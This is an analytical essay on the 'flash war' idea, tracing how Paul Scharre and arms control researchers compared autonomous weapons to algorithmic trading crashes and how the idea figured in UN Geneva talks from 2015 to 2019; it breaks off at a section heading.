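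Part IV has less about flash war than its title suggests. Most of chapter 13 is about stock trading, chapter 14 is about cyberspace, and chapter 15 is about human-level AI, which has little to do with flash war. The new material since 2016 comes largely from interviews. In one of them, Bradford Tousley of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, raised a serious objection to the whole idea of flash war, and Scharre largely accepted it.

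### The runaway gun and the forest fire

When a gunner releases a machine gun's trigger, a metal catch called the sear stops the moving parts. If the sear is worn or missing, the gun keeps firing until it runs out of ammunition or somebody breaks the belt that feeds it. Soldiers call this a runaway gun. It happened at Scharre's outpost in Afghanistan when a gunner tried to take apart a loaded weapon, but the bullets hit only a wall. In 2007 a South African anti-aircraft gun ran away on a firing range and killed nine soldiers. The gun was not autonomous and the fault was probably mechanical, although some news reports blamed a robot.

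Chapter 12 compares an autonomous weapon that nobody can stop to a runaway gun. Scharre thinks the autonomous weapon would be worse, because it aims every shot and the rest of its fleet may have the same fault. He asks readers to imagine setting an Aegis warship to fire automatically, pointing it towards an area without radio contact and taking everyone off the ship. When he asked Captain Galluch of the Navy's Aegis training centre about this, it was the only question in a four-hour interview that Galluch could not answer at once. Galluch then suggested building and testing such a weapon in small steps, and expected an early accident like the *Vincennes* shootdown.

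In chapter 13, Scharre compares Knight Capital's failure, which hurt mainly one company, to a runaway gun, and the 2010 crash to a forest fire. One badly designed program started the crash, and the state of the market let it spread. The fire comparison is useful for flash war because whether a stray shot starts one depends mostly on what the other side has programmed its weapons to do.

Scharre does not always distinguish the runaway gun from machines reacting to each other. When he turns from markets to war, his examples of lost control are an American drone that strayed 23 miles towards Washington in 2010, a stealth drone that ended up in Iranian hands in 2011, and an Army drone that flew more than 600 miles in 2017 before crashing in a Colorado forest. In each case one machine got away from its owners without firing, and no opposing machine reacted.

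### The arms race in speed

Trading firms pay extra to move their servers a few feet closer to an exchange's own, because a lead of a few microseconds (millionths of a second) can decide who gets a profitable trade. A firm that waited for a person to approve each trade would never get one. Scharre fears that militaries will come under similar pressure:

1. The side whose weapons react faster wins more engagements.
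2. Waiting for a person takes time, so a side can react faster by removing the person.
3. The other side loses engagements, or expects to, and removes its people too.
4. Neither side is now faster than the other, and both have less control than they wanted.

The payoffs below illustrate the argument and do not come from the book. Two states each choose whether to keep human approval for attacks. The faster side gains 3 points and the slower side loses 3. A state that removes approval loses 1 point for the accidents its own weapons will cause. If both remove it, each loses 1 more point for the risk that their weapons will trigger each other.

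| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps approval | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −3, B: 2 |
| A removes approval | A: 2, B: −3 | A: −2, B: −2 |

A scores higher by removing approval whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both remove it and score −2, when both could have scored 0 by keeping it. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one Velez-Green saw in hacking back, except that it arises before anyone has fired.

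Let *s* be the value of speed, *r* the loss from a state's own accidents and *e* the extra loss when both sides automate. A state gains by removing approval against a slower rival if *s* is greater than *r*, and against a rival that has already automated only if *s* is greater than *r* + *e*. Suppose each side loses 3 points instead of 1 from the risk of a flash war. Two automated states then score −4 each, so a state facing an automated rival does better by staying slow and scoring −3. Each state would like to automate only if its rival does not.

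The two parts of Scharre's warning are therefore in tension. The worse a flash war would be, the less reason a state has to copy a rival that has automated, provided its leaders judge the danger correctly. But they may misjudge it. In chapter 18, David Danks, who studies human and machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, tells Scharre that people are poor at predicting systems with feedback loops and at judging risks they have never experienced. Leaders who underestimate *e* may join a race they would otherwise have avoided.

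The result also depends on the faster side winning fights. In an extract Big Think published from his later book *Four Battlegrounds*, Scharre refers to a "gunslinger advantage" and predicts that militaries will automate wherever shooting first by a split second makes survival much more likely. That describes missile defence and some cyber attacks well, but much of war poorly. Scharre points out in chapter 19 of the 2018 book that attackers have more choice over when and where to strike, so they need speed more to carry out an attack than to decide on one.

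Finally, the states must be unable to make an agreement they can verify. If each could see whether the other still required human approval, each could promise to require it for as long as the other did. Scharre thinks verification would be very hard, because a software patch might be enough to make an armed robot fully autonomous.

American officials felt the pressure to automate. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Future of War*, a set of briefing slides from October 2018, Scharre quotes Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asking in 2016 how the United States should respond if rivals' "Terminators" made faster decisions, "even if they're bad". Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, also said in 2016 that the country would be at a fundamental disadvantage if others automated and it did not. But General Paul Selva, the second most senior officer in the armed forces, said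 in 2017 that he wanted to keep people involved in lethal decisions.

There was little evidence of a race to build autonomous weapons up to 2018. In a May 2018 Carnegie Council talk on *Army of None*, Scharre described how in the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships and attack them. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s. The Navy people he spoke to had wondered why anyone would launch an expensive missile without knowing where the target was. That objection is weaker for a drone that can return, but institutions also resist such weapons. According to Scharre, naval aviators did not want a stealth combat drone, so the Navy was building a robot tanker instead.

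He concludes in chapter 19 that the main reason for building fully autonomous weapons seems to be the belief that others might build them. That belief alone could drive an arms race, even if the weapons proved to be of little use.

### How a flash war would start and spread

Scharre starts with peacetime brinkmanship, in which rival forces manoeuvre close to each other without shooting. In 2013 China flew a drone over the Senkaku Islands, which both China and Japan claim. Japan sent up a fighter, and the drone eventually left. Japan then announced that it would shoot down any drone that entered its territory, a tougher rule than it had for crewed aircraft. China answered that it would treat shooting one down as an act of war and "strike back".

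People made both threats, and people would have had to carry them out. If both were programmed into software, carrying out the first would automatically trigger the second. A drone would cross a line, a Japanese battery would shoot it down, and a ship would fire on the battery. The exchange would stop there unless Japan had also automated its next response.

In practice, most of these incidents have not escalated. By 2018, Pakistan, Israel, Syria and Turkey had all shot down intruding drones without setting off a larger conflict. Scharre suggests this was partly because nobody disputed whose airspace it was, and he expects more trouble where both sides claim the same territory.

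For the fighting to spread, the machines must be connected. Heather Roff, then a researcher at Arizona State University, told Scharre that she worried less about a single robot than about "networks of systems". Her example was the India-Pakistan border, with autonomous patrols on both sides that could escalate in self-defence and were linked to other systems. A networked drone that returns fire can bring in every weapon within range, not just those it carries. As in the market studies, the spread depends on the average number of further attacks that each attack triggers, and links between weapons raise that number.

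Tousley called automated trading a "great analogy" for the unexpected side effects of complex machines. But he was not worried about a flash war, he said, because even a hypersonic weapon might take 20 minutes to fly 700 miles, whereas trading programs react in a tiny fraction of a second. He made exceptions for electronic warfare and cyberspace.

In chapter 14 Scharre agrees with him. He writes that a physical war spiralling out of control "in mere seconds seems unlikely", and that accidents with autonomous weapons would probably unfold over minutes or hours, so people could see what was happening and at least try to limit the damage. But he considers a flash cyberwar "a real possibility".

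This is a large concession from Scharre, who did most to spread the phrase. In the physical scenario that remains, weapons quickly do something irreversible, perhaps by accident, and governments then choose to go to war over it. He compares this to Pearl Harbor, and doubts that the United States would have held back if Japan had blamed the attack on a rogue admiral. Machines do most of the escalating only in the cyber scenario.

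The concession may go slightly too far. Missiles need minutes to cross hundreds of miles, but rival drones may patrol within sight of each other. In chapter 1, Scharre describes a mock battle at Camp Roberts in California, where researchers from the Naval Postgraduate School flew two swarms of ten drones against each other. The commanders did little more than click a button to start. The swarms met within seconds, and each drone manoeuvred by itself for a simulated shot at an enemy. A real clash like this could end before any officer understood it, and distance would mainly slow its spread to other places.

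Scharre's main worry in cyberspace is automated hacking back, as Velez-Green's was in 2015. Scharre adds that attackers often operate through hijacked computers, so a counterattack may hit somebody uninvolved in a third country. Although Work was willing to let machines launch cyber counterattacks, he described to Scharre how one might disable a control system and crash an aeroplane that nobody had decided to bring down, turning a cyber conflict into a lethal one.

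Scharre knew of no public case of automated hacking back, though secrecy makes it hard to rule out. The closest real event in the book is DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge of 2016. In the final, seven machines searched one another's software for flaws, exploited the ones they found and patched their own. The contest showed that machines could attack and defend at high speed without human help, but it did not test escalation, because the organisers had set all seven against one another from the start, on a network cut off from the internet.

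### Control over escalation

In chapter 18, Scharre explains stability with a ball and a pencil. A ball at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when nudged, while a pencil balanced on its tip falls over. In a stable crisis, the effects of a stray shot or a false alarm likewise die away. Scharre compares autonomous weapons with semi-autonomous ones of the same size and range to avoid attributing the effects of drones in general to autonomy.

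He finds that autonomous weapons could make a crisis safer in one way. If weapons need human approval, an enemy can disable them by attacking satellites and radio links, which is a reason to strike first. Such a strike would be less useful against autonomous weapons, but once those links were cut, nobody could recall them. British and American troops fought the Battle of New Orleans in January 1815 because they had not yet heard about the peace treaty signed the previous month. Autonomous weapons that had lost contact could also fight on after their governments had settled, at least until they ran out of fuel or ammunition.

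Scharre considers the effect of speed on a crisis "decidedly negative". He relies on the strategist Thomas Schelling, who thought the greatest mischief in military forces was a "premium on haste", meaning an advantage for whoever attacks first or retaliates fastest. Machines may give leaders more time to think by finding and identifying targets, but they take that time away if they also fire, even when they work perfectly.

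The book's best evidence comes from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Robert McNamara, then secretary of defense, later said that American officials had agreed to attack without further discussion if the Soviets shot down a U-2 spy plane over Cuba. When a U-2 was shot down, the officials changed their minds because it might have been an accident. If they had put their plan into software, the attack would have gone ahead as planned.

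This is a better argument for human control over escalation than the Petrov case, which depends on a faulty sensor and one officer's hunch. Here the officials had wrongly predicted what they themselves would want, and a more reliable machine would not solve that problem. Danks told Scharre that such errors are a real danger in situations people have never faced before.

However, a state may gain from giving up its ability to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Michael Horowitz imagined the American ships that blockaded Cuba as autonomous vessels, programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that crossed the line. The Soviets would have had to turn back or start a war, but only if they believed the ships were programmed this way, which Washington could not have proved without revealing the code. Secrecy therefore makes automatic retaliation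 a poor threat, and it also makes rival weapons hard to predict.

Guaranteed retaliation might also calm leaders. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system that could pass authority for a nuclear strike to an officer in a deep bunker if its sensors detected nuclear explosions and the high command stayed silent. Leaders who trusted it would have had no reason to rush to strike after a doubtful warning. Scharre accepts this logic but thinks the risks of a false detection were tremendous.

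In chapter 21, Scharre proposes a legally nonbinding code of conduct for armed robots. Under the code, robots should fire only when fired upon, and their return fire should be "limited, discriminating, and proportionate". He expects such rules to collapse once a war starts, but doesn't see this as a problem because their purpose is to prevent one. He prefers a ban on autonomous weapons that target people to a ban on all autonomous weapons, but acknowledges that the narrower ban would do nothing for crisis stability.

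The code would stop a robot from shooting at a rival merely for crossing a line. It would not have prevented the invented clash between two drone patrols, because the first drone to fire wrongly believed it was under attack. Like the fail-dangerous rule in the 2016 report, the code has no way to end an exchange of fire. A fixed limit on return fire might provide one, for example by letting each drone fire back once and then requiring it to withdraw. Scharre's word "limited" allows for such a rule, but he does not specify one.

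People can follow much vaguer rules. Scharre said in his interview with 80,000 Hours that commanders can tell them, "You're allowed to use force to defend yourself, but don't start a war." He was unsure whether AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions as people do.

### Markets and war compared

The book's case depends heavily on how closely markets resemble war. Some differences make war safer than trading, and others make it more dangerous.

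| | Markets | War | Effect on the danger in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret algorithms | Firms can test their programs on real market data | States rarely see a rival's software in action | Higher |
| Speed | Microseconds | Often minutes or hours, but milliseconds in cyberspace | Lower, except in cyberspace |
| Exploiting predictable behaviour | Traders do it for profit, and spoofing is a crime | Enemies do it routinely | Higher |
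| Referee | Exchanges can halt trading for everyone | Nobody can halt both sides | Higher |
| Reversibility | Exchanges can cancel trades | Nobody can undo a death | Higher |
| Supply | Programs can send millions of orders | Ammunition and fuel run out, but malware can copy itself | Lower, except in cyberspace |

Scharre concedes the point about speed. In chapter 12 he also lists range, endurance and ammunition as limits on a runaway weapon. They limit a flash war too, but he gives them little weight in Part IV. If two patrols of ten drones meet and each drone carries four missiles, their first clash cannot exceed 80 shots. The fighting can grow beyond that only if other forces join in.

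Malware has no such limit. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, infected over 100,000 computers, although its designers let each copy spread by USB drive to only three more. That limit was weak, because if every copy had spread to three more, the total would have passed 100,000 after eleven rounds. Stuxnet also had an expiry date, 24 June 2012, after which it was supposed to erase itself. An expiry date needs neither a referee nor a radio link, so it might also suit automated counterattacks.

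Militaries don't get to practice against a rival's weapons the way trading firms can practice in the market. Trading firms also hide their programs from rivals, but they can run a new one on real prices without making trades, and they get new evidence from the market every working day.

Deception is also more of a problem in war than in markets. In 2013 someone hacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and reported explosions at the White House, and share prices plunged until the agency corrected the story. An enemy can disguise its weapons as civilian objects or set out dummies to draw fire. A third party could try to trick two rivals' weapons into shooting at each other.

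Scharre's two pieces of advice about predictability are hard to reconcile. In chapter 10 he says a safe autonomous weapon would have to be predictable to its user but not to the enemy. In chapter 21 he wants rivals to be able to predict how each other's robots will behave. A military could try to be predictable in a crisis and unpredictable in battle, but its rival would be studying it in both situations.

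Scharre became less hopeful about circuit breakers over time. A 2015 article in Defense One had recommended "human circuit breakers" for failing weapons. In chapter 14 of the book, he warns that human oversight of automated hacking back would be "merely the illusion of safety", because nobody could step in fast enough. Work thought that operators could simply shut down a swarm that misbehaved. Scharre replied that the swarm might be out of contact, or that the fault might block the shutdown command. He had also acknowledged in 2016 that no switch could halt both sides.

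Markets also have a way of recovering that war lacks. When shares fell far below their usual value in 2010, other investors stood to gain by buying them, and most prices were back to normal within half an hour. In war, deaths tend to give both sides more reason to go on fighting. Scharre describes the market's recovery and the irreversible damage of war in neighbouring chapters but does not connect them, so his analogy understates the danger on this point.

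### The version that reached the public

Most people met the argument in a much shorter form, Scharre's article *A Million Mistakes a Second*, which Foreign Policy published on 13 September 2018. Scharre opens with militaries racing to build more autonomous drones, missiles and cyberweapons. He mentions the "battlefield singularity", a term Chinese military academics have used for the point at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions. He then discusses flash crashes, points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers, and warns that a flash war would be "downright disastrous".

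That opening treats drones, missiles and cyberweapons alike, while the book separates them. A million mistakes a second is one every microsecond, the timescale of high-frequency trading. Scharre had written five months earlier that events involving physical weapons would probably take minutes or hours.

Scharre's Carnegie Council talk followed a similar pattern. In his prepared remarks, he moved from trading programs to a possible flash war in a few sentences, without distinguishing physical from cyber conflict. He made the distinction only when the host, Joanne Myers, asked whether autonomous weapons were more worrying in cyberspace. He said they were, and conceded that a flash war between physical weapons was "probably not that plausible".

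In the later 80,000 Hours interview, Scharre imagined thousands of drones on each side fighting along an entire front, perhaps several decades from now, while human commanders watched like coaches on the sidelines and adjusted the general plan. There would be too many decisions for people to make, even though missiles would fly no faster than before. In this version a war is already under way, and the main difficulty is controlling and ending it. He said he liked the idea of a speed limit on warfare but did not know how to impose one.

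## How arms control experts and campaigners took up the idea, 2015 to 2019

Scharre and colleagues made the market comparison in CNAS's primer for the April 2015 talks in Geneva, and Scharre added the phrase "flash war" in his CNAS speech at the talks. The primer's only recommendation is that governments look more closely, perhaps in a working group, at strategic stability, which includes crisis stability and the avoidance of arms races.

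Others raised the subject that week too. Jean-Marc Rickli, a security researcher, gave a presentation on strategic stability on 16 April. Mary Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, noted in *Report on Activities* (2015) that China feared the weapons would upset the strategic balance, but she described a meeting that was mainly about human control and the law. Of the 32 countries that spoke in the opening debate, 18 were interested in "meaningful human control", roughly the idea that people should make informed decisions about attacks and not just press a button when a machine prompts them.

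### The UN institute's work on accidents

The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) held a lunchtime event on risk on 11 April 2016, the day the next round of talks opened. In the invitation, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), the organisers complained that the debate had concentrated on the legal and ethical risks of weapons that work as intended and had neglected technological, strategic and unintentional risks. The invitation mentions neither flash war nor the markets.

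Scharre gave a talk called "Flash War: Autonomous weapons and strategic stability". John Borrie of UNIDIR spoke about unintentional risk, Heather Roff about new combinations of technology, and the ethicist Wendell Wallach about ways forward. In his slides, *Unintentional risks*, Borrie (2016) raised only the general worry, asking how autonomous weapons might behave in ways their designers did not intend and whether anyone had mapped those risks. Roff belonged to the Campaign, according to Wareham (2016) in *Report on Activities*, and Wallach published an article the following year on how to achieve a ban.

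Later that year, Borrie wrote a longer paper, UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), which uses both the phrase and the market comparison. A diagram of possible causes of failure includes "inadvertent interactions ('flash war')" alongside hacking and jamming. On flash crashes, Borrie cited Scharre's talk and an Australian broadcast interview with Noel Sharkey, the roboticist and campaigner.

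The diagram's placement of flash war is slightly misleading, because a flash war can happen while every weapon works as programmed. The paper's main passage on crisis escalation describes a different problem, in which machines pursue a goal nobody intended, such as keeping everyone, including friendly forces, out of an area. One side's weapons alone could do that.

Most of the paper is about whether people can prevent accidents. Borrie used Perrow's accident theory, as Scharre had, but he was less confident in Scharre's remedy of combining people and machines. He argued that adding a backup can cause accidents, because it gives a system more parts that may interact unexpectedly and encourages operators to take risks. Some aircraft have crashed while the autopilot was working correctly, because the pilots were distracted or had misunderstood what it was doing. A person supervising an autonomous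 weapon might get even less information about what the machine was about to do. Borrie worried that these supervisors would become scapegoats for systems they could not understand or control.

These examples show that human supervision sometimes fails, though they don't show that weapons would be safer without it. They weaken the case for relying on a "human circuit breaker" to stop a flash war, because that person would have to understand two unfamiliar systems at once.

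Borrie discussed three responses. Governments could prohibit the weapons, or suspend their introduction until there were agreed standards for preventing accidents, with the burden of proof on those who wanted to use them. They could instead develop technical standards for testing. At the least, they could include accidents in the Geneva talks. He thought a prohibition or moratorium was unlikely.

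In 2017 a formal group of government experts took over from the informal meetings. UNIDIR prepared a primer for the group's first session, *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2017). Its two-paragraph section on strategic stability uses "flash war" for the danger that autonomy will encourage militaries to shorten the time between decision and action. This meaning is broader than CNAS's, because it could include a war in which people make all the decisions but have to make them too quickly.

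Scharre addressed the government experts on 15 November 2017. His short speech, *Remarks by Paul Scharre to the United Nations Group of Governmental Experts* (2017), used neither the phrase "flash war" nor the market comparison. He talked about the speed of progress in AI, using the example of AlphaGo Zero, which had taught itself the board game Go in three days and beaten the version that defeated a top human player by 100 games to zero. He then asked which decisions people would still want to make in war if they had every technology they could imagine. The only hint of flash war was the word "strategic" in a list of reasons for human involvement. Scharre published a book with a part called "Flash War" five months later, but he did not press the argument here on the governments that could have acted on it, perhaps because he chose a subject on which delegates were more likely to agree.

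### Altmann and Sauer on opposing swarms

Jürgen Altmann and Frank Sauer developed the argument much further. Both were German members of ICRAC, the robot arms control committee that had helped found the Campaign. Altmann was the physicist who had warned about rival fleets by 2013, and Sauer was a political scientist at the Bundeswehr University in Munich. They published a short version, *Speed Kills* (2016), three days before the April 2016 talks. Sauer repeated the argument that October in *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (2016), in the magazine Arms Control Today. Their full version, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), appeared in the journal Survival. All three compare weapons with trading programs, and none uses "flash war" in its argument.

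Their scenario develops Altmann's earlier one, with swarms in place of fleets. In a severe political crisis, each side has deployed a swarm of autonomous weapons close to the other's. A coordinated attack could destroy a swarm in the few seconds a missile takes to arrive, so software has to decide whether to evade or shoot. After a false alarm, a sudden movement by the other swarm or a malfunction, one swarm shoots to avoid losing its weapons, and the other responds. The crisis may become a war, or an existing war may become more violent.

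A simple formula, which is not in their article, can express the pressure to shoot early. Let *L* be the extra loss from waiting if the attack is real, *C* the harm from shooting if the alarm is false, and *p* the probability that the attack is real. Shooting is the better choice when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *L*). If losing the swarm would be nine times as bad as a needless fight, the software should shoot when *p* is above 10 per cent. If a needless fight would be nine times as bad as losing the swarm, the threshold rises to 90 per cent. An officer who wants to save the swarm and a government that wants to avoid a war would therefore set very different thresholds.

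This is in tension with Altmann and Sauer's prediction, in the same article, that swarms will be cheap and disposable. A government loses less by waiting if its drones are cheap, so it should be more willing to wait. The pressure to shoot remains strong only if the swarm protects something valuable, or if its loss would leave the country open to further attack.

Altmann and Sauer supported the scenario by citing the Amazon price loop and the 2010 crash as evidence that competing programs can drive each other to extremes. They credited circuit breakers with stopping the crash, which is only partly right, because many shares kept falling after the pause in Chicago. Like Scharre, they pointed out that nobody has the authority to halt both sides in a war.

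They used Cold War false alarms to show the value of time. Bombers and cruise missiles would have taken hours to arrive, and ballistic missiles 10 to 30 minutes, so officers could check a warning before acting on it. Two swarms facing each other would leave no time for that. The comparison is a good argument for keeping rival weapons apart. But in the Cold War cases only one side's warning system went wrong, and no enemy machine reacted to it. These cases show how the first mistaken shot might happen, and the market cases show how an exchange might grow, but neither shows both steps happening between weapons.

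In his 2016 article, Sauer called fratricide that happens too fast for people to stop a "tactical" concern that gives militaries a reason to keep people involved. He treated escalation between adversaries as a separate, strategic concern. The Survival article links the two loosely, presenting the risk of fratricide as a sign of wider danger to strategic stability.

In their 2017 article, Altmann and Sauer also warned about deliberate attacks. Swarms put no soldiers at risk, may cost little, and can approach from many directions at once, so a government might be tempted to strike first. They were especially worried about swarms that could damage the antennas and sensors of nuclear forces or help to find missile submarines. Even if an attacker doubted that it could disarm its enemy, the possibility would make both sides more nervous. Leaders would have chosen a war that began this way, so it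 would not be a flash war, but the same fears could create a crisis in which a flash war might start.

They wrote that war games had "confirmed" that uncrewed systems make leaders more willing to use force, citing a 2016 CNAS exercise. "Confirmed" is too strong, since a war game shows only how some players behaved in an invented situation. They were more careful about their own mechanism, and accepted that it would not work against an enemy without autonomous weapons.

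### The same danger and different remedies

CNAS and the campaigners agreed that interacting weapons might start a war, but disagreed about what governments should do. The campaigners wanted a ban, while CNAS wanted human judgement, fail-safes and agreed norms. CNAS's *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) repeated the centre's 2015 objection to arguments for a ban based on current technology, saying that they "make little sense". This objection still did not answer the escalation argument for a ban. The 2015 primer had also rejected one of the campaigners' moral arguments, saying that the law of war gives combatants no right to a dignified death.

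The campaigners already had legal and moral reasons for a ban, and the risk of escalation gave them another. Wareham wrote in 2015 that requiring meaningful human control would have the same result as a ban, and Sauer called the two policies "two sides of the same coin". The Campaign used "human control" in a stricter sense, to mean control over every individual attack. Requiring this would prevent a flash war if people had time to refuse each shot. A weapon that fires while somebody watches would not meet the requirement, but many people would still say it was under human control, so delegates could agree to require "human control" without agreeing on a policy.

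Mark Gubrud, who had worked with Altmann on the subject since 2004, criticised Scharre's remedies. In *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, a 2016 guest essay for IEEE Spectrum, he warned that networks of weapons designed in secret by hostile teams could accidentally start a war and then escalate it. He thought it would be hard for people to stay calm while machines reported an attack, and that the weapons might be fighting before anybody had identified a false alarm. He also argued that governments unable to agree on a simple ban were unlikely to agree on complicated "rules of the road". That argument is weak, because a simple ban may require governments to give up much more than complicated rules would. The American and Soviet rules of 1972 for encounters at sea, for example, did not require either side to give up any ships.

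Altmann and Sauer considered three alternatives to a ban:

- A moratorium would buy time, but states could easily break it because so much of the technology is civilian.
- A voluntary code of conduct on the law of war and legal reviews of weapons would do nothing for strategic stability.
- The leading military powers could limit or prevent encounters between autonomous weapons, especially swarms, and put targets such as nuclear weapons off limits.

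The third option is close to what Scharre had in mind. Altmann and Sauer rejected it partly because they thought no capable state would accept giving up so much military power. But a full ban would require those states to give up even more. A ban would also address the legal and ethical objections, which might win it wider political support, though this would probably not persuade the states with the most to lose.

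Their own account of escalation is another reason to take the narrower agreement seriously. If a flash war needs autonomous weapons on both sides, an agreement between two rivals could remove much of the danger between them, whereas a treaty to protect civilians from such weapons would need far more members.

Either approach is hard to verify, because a weapon's owner could change its software within minutes of an inspection. Altmann and Sauer proposed that each weapon keep a secure record of the data exchanged with its operators. Other governments could demand the record after a suspicious attack. This might discourage cheating in peacetime, but a government that expected war within hours might not care about a later investigation.

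A ban would also need a carefully drawn exception for defensive systems. Sauer was willing to exempt systems that only shoot down incoming munitions to protect lives. But he pointed out that some existing systems automatically fire back at the source of an attack. If the exception covered those too, two sides could still have a flash war without breaking the treaty.

Escalation was less prominent in the Campaign's reporting than in the work of these academics. Wareham did not mention it in her summary of the 2015 meeting, and in her 2016 summary she mentioned stability only in a list of topics for the government experts. Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016) introduces the debate as one about the "legality and desirability" of the weapons. Some prominent campaigners, however, raised the danger. IEET's *Why Stopping Killer Robots Is A Battle Worth Fighting*, an article based partly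 on Sharkey's views, warns that fast, unreliable and hackable weapons could trigger an accidental conflict.

The Campaign's website hosts CNAS's 2016 report on operational risk, in which Scharre did not call for a ban, but this is weak evidence that the campaigners endorsed his argument. The copy appears to date from 2021, and the site also hosts the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the record of a Red Cross expert meeting, so the Campaign may have just been collecting documents on the subject. Its members certainly knew CNAS's work, since some of them had attended the centre's workshops in December 2014 and February 2015.

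### A flash war without fully autonomous weapons

In 2018 three American officers published an essay that imagined a "flash war" in which neither side used fully autonomous weapons. Their use of the phrase departed further from the CNAS texts of 2015, in which the danger came from autonomous systems reacting to each other.

A flash war is possible in principle between supervised weapons, and also between forces in which people approve every attack but rely on software to find targets and recommend a response. In its 2017 primer, UNIDIR calls this autonomy "at rest" because the software advises people without controlling a weapon. If two rival headquarters each had ten seconds to accept a recommendation, they could escalate almost as fast as two machines.

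A ban on autonomous weapons would not prevent a flash war unless it also guaranteed people enough time to think. Sauer argued in 2016 that people are no longer relevant to a decision if their brains have no time to evaluate it. CNAS's preferred safeguard, using a person as a circuit breaker, has the same weakness, because a hurried officer is unlikely to do this well.

The wider meaning makes "flash war" more useful as a warning about the pace of war, but it weakens the term as a claim about machines. If the term covers any war that moves too fast for careful decisions, it could include the mobilisations of 1914.

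### The effect on the Geneva talks

The phrase and the market comparison did not always travel together:

| Text or talk | Date | "Flash war" | Market comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scharre and colleagues' primer | April 2015 | No | Yes |
| Scharre's speech for CNAS | April 2015 | Yes | Yes |
| Altmann and Sauer's short article | April 2016 | No | Yes |
| UNIDIR's invitation | April 2016 | No | No |
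| Borrie's slides | April 2016 | No | No |
| Scharre's talk at the same event | April 2016 | Yes | Apparently |
| IEEE Spectrum's essay by Gubrud | 2016 | No | No |
| Sauer's article | October 2016 | No | Yes |
| UNIDIR's paper by Borrie | 2016 | Yes | Yes |
| Altmann and Sauer's journal article | September 2017 | No | Yes |
| UNIDIR's primer | 2017 | Yes | Not in the passage on flash war |
| Scharre's remarks | November 2017 | No | No |

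In these texts, only Scharre and UNIDIR used the phrase "flash war". The advocates of a ban made much the same argument without it, so counting uses of the phrase would understate how far the idea had spread.

Stability may have become a more regular part of the talks. By Wareham's account, the April 2016 meeting gave two sessions to security, as many as to humanitarian law. It also recommended that the government experts consider regional and global stability, the threshold for armed conflict and the risk of an arms race. But the 2015 meeting had already included a presentation on stability, and the 2016 list does not specifically include machines reacting to each other. CNAS had suggested a working group on stability, but governments then created a group to consider autonomous weapons in general, with a working definition among its first tasks.

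The governments' talks remained centred on humanitarian law. UNIDIR wrote in 2017 that governments had framed the whole discussion that way by holding it under the CCW, and suggested that some concerns might need another forum. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, later reported the same criticism, that the talks did not fully cover some subjects, including unintended escalation.

The idea of flash war never fit the CCW well, because the treaty restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. A drone that shoots down another drone over the open sea could start a war without doing either.

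## Objections to the flash war claim and the tests made since 2018

Sceptics of the flash war idea argue that commanders would never field weapons that might start a war by themselves, or that governments would not fight over a machine's mistake. Some of the people who introduced the phrase in 2015 took these doubts seriously. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) acknowledged that there is no known case of an accidental war. They wrote that accidents had often raised tensions between countries without leading to escalation.

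### Whether commanders would field weapons they cannot control

One objection is that commanders want weapons that follow orders, so no sensible general would deploy a drone that might start an unwanted war. American officers often talk this way. General Robin Rand, who ran the command in charge of the Air Force's nuclear bombers, said in 2016 that he wanted the new B-21 bomber to carry a crew because he liked "the man in the loop". Military culture adds to the resistance to autonomy. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Air Force drone pilots wear flight suits to sit in a cockpit on the ground. The Army cares less about pilots, and it adopted automated take-off and landing sooner.

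Horowitz and colleagues suggested that governments might avoid brinkmanship if they saw automation as unreliable, but might take risks they did not understand if they overrated it.

The objection is weakest for countries that feel vulnerable. Horowitz and colleagues argued that a state has more reason to accept risky automation if it fears losing its nuclear forces to a first strike. One of their examples is Poseidon, a nuclear-armed Russian torpedo designed to cross an ocean without a crew. Poseidon is far too slow for a flash war, and Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence that it could choose its own target, but it suggests that a government may build a weapon it cannot reliably stop. At its reported top speed of 70 knots, it would need about 41 hours to get from the Denmark Strait, near Iceland, to New York. If Russia could not recall it, Russia and the United States might agree to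 stop fighting while it was still on its way.

A state may also give up control on purpose, to make a threat believable. Leys (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises*, imagined armed robots replacing the American soldiers on South Korea's border with the North. An attack that destroyed robots would put less pressure on Washington to fight than one that killed Americans, so South Korea might doubt that its ally would help. Washington could reassure it by programming the robots to attack and cut off contact with American commanders if enough North Korean troops crossed the border. Leys warned that a computer glitch or a large military exercise could set the robots off.

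At least one government may already have considered automatic retaliation in cyberspace. Edward Snowden, the former contractor who leaked American intelligence files, told Wired in 2014 that the National Security Agency was developing a program called MonsterMind. He said it would block foreign cyberattacks automatically and could also strike back with no person involved.

A further weakness is that commanders can reject an uncontrollable weapon only if they know they cannot control it, and they cannot test it against a rival's secret software. Leys doubted that experience would solve this, because both sides would keep replacing their systems, and the lessons of one encounter might not apply to the next. Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* treats faster operation and reduced human control as separate features of autonomous weapons. A commander may buy a weapon for its speed without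 realising how much control will be lost.

Military caution is a good reason to expect slow adoption, especially in peacetime, but it is less useful for predicting what an army will do once it is losing and concludes that its people are too slow. Scharre said in an interview that "the ultimate arbiter is what works on the battlefield".

### Whether governments would go to war over a machine's mistake

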